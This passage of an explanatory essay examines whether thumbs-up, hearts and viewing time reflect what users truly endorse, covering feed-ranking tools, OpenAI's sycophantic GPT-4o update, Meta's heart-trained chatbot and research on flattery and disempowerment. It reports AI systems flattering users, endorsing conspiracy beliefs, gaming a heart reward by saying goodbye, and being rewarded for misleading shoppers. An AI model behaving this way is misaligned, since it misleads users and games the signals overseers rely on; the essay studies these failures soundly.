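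To measure what a user endorses, a researcher would have to let them try more than one feed and then ask which they were glad to have had. Khambatta and colleagues came fairly close by asking people, after they had read an article, whether their time was well spent, but each person tried only one feed. Kim and colleagues let people compare two feeds side by side, but people hadn't used either one over time. Both methods require much more of people than a one-question survey does.

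### Feeds that prompt reflection

One approach is to ask people about their general values and let software apply the answers to each post. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that uses the same 19 values as the X study. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, either with sliders or through a questionnaire. The system multiplies each score by its weight and ranks the posts by their totals.

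Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1, dominance a weight of −0.5 and everything else 0. A post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for dominance gets 4 − 1 = 3 points. A post that scores 1 for caring and 6 for dominance gets 1 − 3 = −2, and appears lower in the feed even if many people are arguing in the replies. The user answers a limited number of questions once, instead of rating thousands of posts. But how well the weights reflect what users want depends on how well they understand them, and few people know in advance what a feed with less dominance would be like.

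In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue that people work out what they want from a feed gradually, while using it. Compass is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. Users create preferences to see more of something or avoid it. If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, Compass may suggest avoiding such clips. It asks users whether a video fits a preference only when its estimate is uncertain, much as the value-of-information rule recommends. It also gives users summaries of what they have been watching, in case the pattern surprises them.

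YouTube's algorithm responds mainly to behaviour, so Compass then turns people's answers into artificial behavioural signals. If fewer than 6% of recent videos match something the user wants more of, it searches for such videos in a background tab, then plays and likes them so that YouTube will recommend others. If that doesn't work, it inserts videos into the feed directly. It also removes videos the user wants to avoid.

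Barua and colleagues tested Compass for ten days with 15 people. Eight used the full version, and seven used a version without prompts, where they had to open a separate page to change their preferences. People refined their preferences 11.5 times on average with the full version and 0.14 times with the other. One person in the second group forgot the system existed. This suggests that the burden of asking depends a great deal on when the question appears. People using the full version also rejected fewer prompts as the sessions went on.

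With the full version, videos matching what people wanted to see more of made up 49.3% of the feed and 58.7% of viewing time. With the other version, they made up 20.3% of the feed and 21.0% of viewing time. People watched more of what they had asked for when the feed contained more of it, so their earlier viewing had partly reflected what YouTube offered them. This is a reason to be careful about treating any viewing history as evidence of a fixed taste.

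Adding matching videos should raise their share of the feed, so that result is less informative than whether people welcomed the change. Participants felt more in control. They also rated their time as better spent, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The study had only 15 participants, recruited through personal contacts, so only a very large difference would have been significant. Most of their written preferences were about topics, such as Beatles history or New York restaurants, and few were about how long they wanted to keep watching. Compass could therefore satisfy every preference someone listed and still give them a feed they find hard to close.

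## Whether approval of AI answers shows what people endorse

A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer may be no better evidence of what people endorse than the time they spend on a feed, even though it is a reply to a question. People give it with one tap, seconds after reading, when they know how pleasant the answer is but often not whether it is true. In the Kleinberg model's terms, a person's impulsive side can drive that tap as easily as the decision to watch another video.

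LawZero's *Are you the customer, or the product?* argues that developers train on users' reactions because these are inexpensive to gather, while checking whether an answer is true or helps the user is slow and expensive. If so, cost affects what developers ask users as well as whether they ask at all. A developer that does ask will tend to ask whether the user liked the answer, because that is the cheapest question.

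### ChatGPT's flattering update

In spring 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. In an April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model handled memory and gave it fresher data.

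Engineers built many versions of the update and tried a handful on some users in A/B tests. Users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees cited in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. This was a case of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh good numbers against a few people's impressions, and it decided based on the numbers.

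The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. Complaints followed immediately. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said the idea had potential. OpenAI says the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

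OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together made the model more sycophantic. It believes they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the thumbs ratings probably made this worse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account, in which OpenAI's teams found they had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

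Neither account isolates the effect of the ratings. Doing so would require comparing two models trained identically except for the new signal, but the A/B tests compared whole versions. Some evidence also suggests another cause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the March version that the company had just restored. If the thumbs signal was new in April, something else had made the March version flatter people.

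The episode is stronger evidence about how to test a model. Users' stated preferences and their daily visits both favoured HH, so asking users and observing them both failed. One reason may be that people in the tests judged one answer at a time. People enjoy a single compliment but learn to ignore compliments when every idea gets one. Some users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) said that ChatGPT's feedback had become meaningless because it would validate any position.

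### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaner experiment at Meta. The researchers trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight their training gave to users' approval. They measured approval by the hearts that people can add to a Meta AI message by holding a finger on it. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. Han and colleagues call this implicit feedback, although adding a heart is deliberate.

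They trained a small model to predict whether an answer would get a heart, using a million examples chosen so that 10% had hearts. The chatbot then wrote four answers to each prompt, and training reinforced the one with the highest score. Separate reward models scored helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

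| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase amounts to 28 more per 100,000 messages. The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Helpfulness fell, which Han and colleagues attribute to training for hearts taking up part of a limited effort. The fall may not mean that people dislike helpful answers, since the researchers found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together.

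The chatbot also learned to say goodbye. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes answered unclear messages by repeatedly saying goodbye.

Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. Many of these were probably polite offers such as "How can I help you further?", so losing them may not matter. But a reward for ending conversations would also discourage questions about what the user meant. Cursor's reward for edits had instead led its model to ask too many questions.

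### Conversations that people approved of and regretted

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied approval of conversations that could harm people. They define an AI interaction as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. The last two criteria come close to testing whether the person would endorse the result.

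They had Claude Opus 4.5 look for this potential in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. In some of these, Claude agreed that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against the user. In other conversations, it wrote every message of a romance.

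Sharma and colleagues then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms were rated thumbs-up more often than average.

Some conversations also contained signs that the harm had happened, such as people writing that they had sent a message drafted by Claude and "regretted it instantly". Approval was below average when people seemed to have acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own, but it stayed above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief.

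In Anthropic's summary, people rate such exchanges favourably in the moment and poorly once they appear to have acted on them. But the two sets of ratings come from different conversations, and since the classifier looked for expressions of regret, lower approval was to be expected. The result for false beliefs is more informative because it shows a limit to asking people later. A man who still believes that his colleagues are spying on him will probably still approve of the chatbot that agreed with him.

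The ratings also don't show whether these users would have preferred a different answer, and people who rate answers may differ from those who don't.

Approval of such conversations doesn't necessarily carry over into training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers by how much people should like them, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to get Claude to take over people's judgment. The answers it chose were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random. So the preference model didn't favour disempowering answers the way users seemed to, but it didn't reduce them either.

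### What flattery does to people who like it

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on the effects of flattery, with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it.

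People who got the chatbot's endorsement were 13% more inclined to use it again. They also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Across the three experiments, people rated the quality of flattering answers 9% to 15% higher.

Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They approved of it partly because they thought its opinions were impartial, and they might have withdrawn their approval if they had known otherwise. Developers can't tell from a thumbs-up that the approval rests on this mistaken belief.

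Cheng and colleagues compared endorsing answers only with disapproving ones, so people may like a tactful answer between the two just as much as an endorsement. The researchers couldn't easily test this, because participants tended to read neutral answers as support. The researchers also heard only one side of each real conflict, so some participants may have been justified in feeling they were in the right. The other two experiments used disputes in which an online community had judged the person to be in the wrong. They found larger effects, but participants only imagined being that person.

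*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic AI over several weeks. The conversations kept making them feel good, but they felt no more connected to the people in their lives and became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically that agreement can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a woman is trying to work out a rule that picks numbers from 1 to 100. The rule is "even numbers", but she thinks "multiples of four" is equally likely. If a chatbot shows her three random even numbers, there is a 7 in 8 chance that at least one isn't a multiple of four, which would rule out the wrong rule.

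A sycophantic chatbot instead picks examples that fit her guess, such as 8, 20 and 64. There are 25 multiples of four and 50 even numbers, so she should consider each example twice as likely under the wrong rule, multiples of four, as under the right one. After three examples, the odds are 8 to 1 in favor of the wrong rule, so she is 89% sure of it and has no reason to press thumbs-down.

In the paper's experiment, 29.5% of people who saw random even numbers discovered the rule, nearly five times the share among those who used an ordinary chatbot. That chatbot behaved just like one told to confirm people's guesses.

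Some people seem to endorse an agreeable assistant. When OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that users were in revolt, partly because they found its successor cold. About 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose GPT-4o every day. They had preferred it for months, even after comparing it with newer models, which is better evidence of endorsement than a quick thumbs-up. But people can also stand by a chatbot that has misled them, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

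### Where approval is useful

Ratings still contain information about quality. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and Liu and colleagues' models answered short questions better after training on complaints. A complaint often points to a particular fault, while users may praise an answer for its tone.

Han and colleagues also found that approval correlated with retention. Among new users of Meta AI, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5%. The correlation may arise because people who already like the product are more likely both to press hearts and to return.

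Their predictor also forecast the results of live tests well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the predictor's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from users. Han and colleagues had not trained any of these versions to earn hearts. A measure that works well for comparing models can get worse once a model is trained to raise it, as the goodbyes show.

### Asking after the outcome is known

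One remedy is to ask people for a rating once they know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, explain why this should help. Let s be a possible fact about a product, such as whether a television has the 8K resolution a customer needs, and U(s) what buying it is then worth. The two kinds of rating roughly measure

immediate rating = Σ b(s)U(s)

later rating = Σ P(s)U(s)

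where b(s) is how likely the customer thinks s is after talking to the assistant, and P(s) is how likely it really is. An assistant can raise the immediate rating by changing what the customer believes, but it can't change the facts about the television.

For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the television has 8K, and buying it is worth 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. If the assistant praises it until the customer is 90% sure it has 8K, the immediate rating is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the later rating is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. If the assistant is honest and the customer buys nothing, both ratings are 0. Training on immediate ratings therefore rewards the lie.

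Liang and colleagues simulated customers using their purchases, because waiting for real customers to do so would take too long. They trained one shopping assistant on ratings that a language model gave right after a conversation, and another on ratings that the model gave after a simulated purchase and its outcome. They then tested both assistants with 200 people, who each had to find a product that met a given requirement. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and then rated the assistant again.

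| Assistant trained on | First rating | Second rating | Share who regretted their choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

People could hardly tell the assistants apart until they knew the outcome. With the assistant trained on later ratings, the first rating was also a fair guide to how good the purchase was, but with the one trained on immediate ratings, the two were not significantly related. Immediate approval was again a better measure when the model had not been trained on it.

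The purchases were imaginary, though, the requirement was easy to check, and participants learned the outcome within minutes. By contrast, someone who takes a chatbot's advice not to apologise to a friend may never find out what an apology would have achieved.

### What a later answer costs

A user can rate an answer immediately with one tap, and the developer can use the rating within hours. To ask for a rating later, the developer has to keep a record of the conversation, wait, and contact the user again, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. Fewer people will reply, and some will have forgotten what the assistant told them.

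Later ratings may still be better value because they are more accurate. Suppose immediate ratings match people's eventual judgment 60% of the time and later ones 90%, and the errors are random. If a is the share that match, the number of ratings needed to tell two models apart is roughly proportional to 1/(2a − 1)². This expression equals 25 for immediate ratings and about 1.6 for later ones, so each later rating is worth 16 immediate ones. Immediate ratings are therefore better value for a developer that can collect 100 of them for the price of one later rating.

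But flattery biases ratings in one direction, and collecting more of them doesn't correct that. If Liang and colleagues had asked 20,000 people instead of 200 for only a first rating, they would have measured the near-tie more precisely but missed the gap of more than a point in the second ratings. Developers could learn more from a few hundred later answers than from millions of thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

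Developers can also make later questions less burdensome. They can ask a small random sample of users and train a model to predict how the rest would answer, as video platforms do. When the traveller next plans a trip, an assistant with memory could ask how the hotel in Lisbon was, since answering would then benefit them.

### Tests for flattery and written principles

Developers can also test a model for flattery without asking its users anything. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts by people an online community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases. A developer could run such a test before every release and have a language model score the answers.

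After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let bad behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. Anthropic developed a sycophancy test in 2022 and reports that the behaviour has become less common with each generation of its models but has not disappeared. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking.

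Written principles are less effective alone. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when it released HH, but OpenAI had no test for whether the model complied. Developers who write principles must also decide how much agreement is good for people. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI can disempower users by substituting its own values for theirs, even if it means well. They suggest that assistants occasionally check in with users to help them reflect.

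Commercial pressure can work against all of these measures. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared more about whether people did what they came for than about how long they spent, and that it also tracked how often they returned. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Daily return was one of the measures HH had done well on.

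OpenAI also began letting customers choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly". This lets users state a lasting preference at a moment when they aren't enjoying a compliment. A friendly assistant doesn't have to flatter, either. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a warm tone didn't significantly change whether people felt in the right or wanted to make amends, but endorsing their behaviour did. OpenAI could therefore give people who miss GPT-4o's warmth a model that is just as warm but more willing to disagree.
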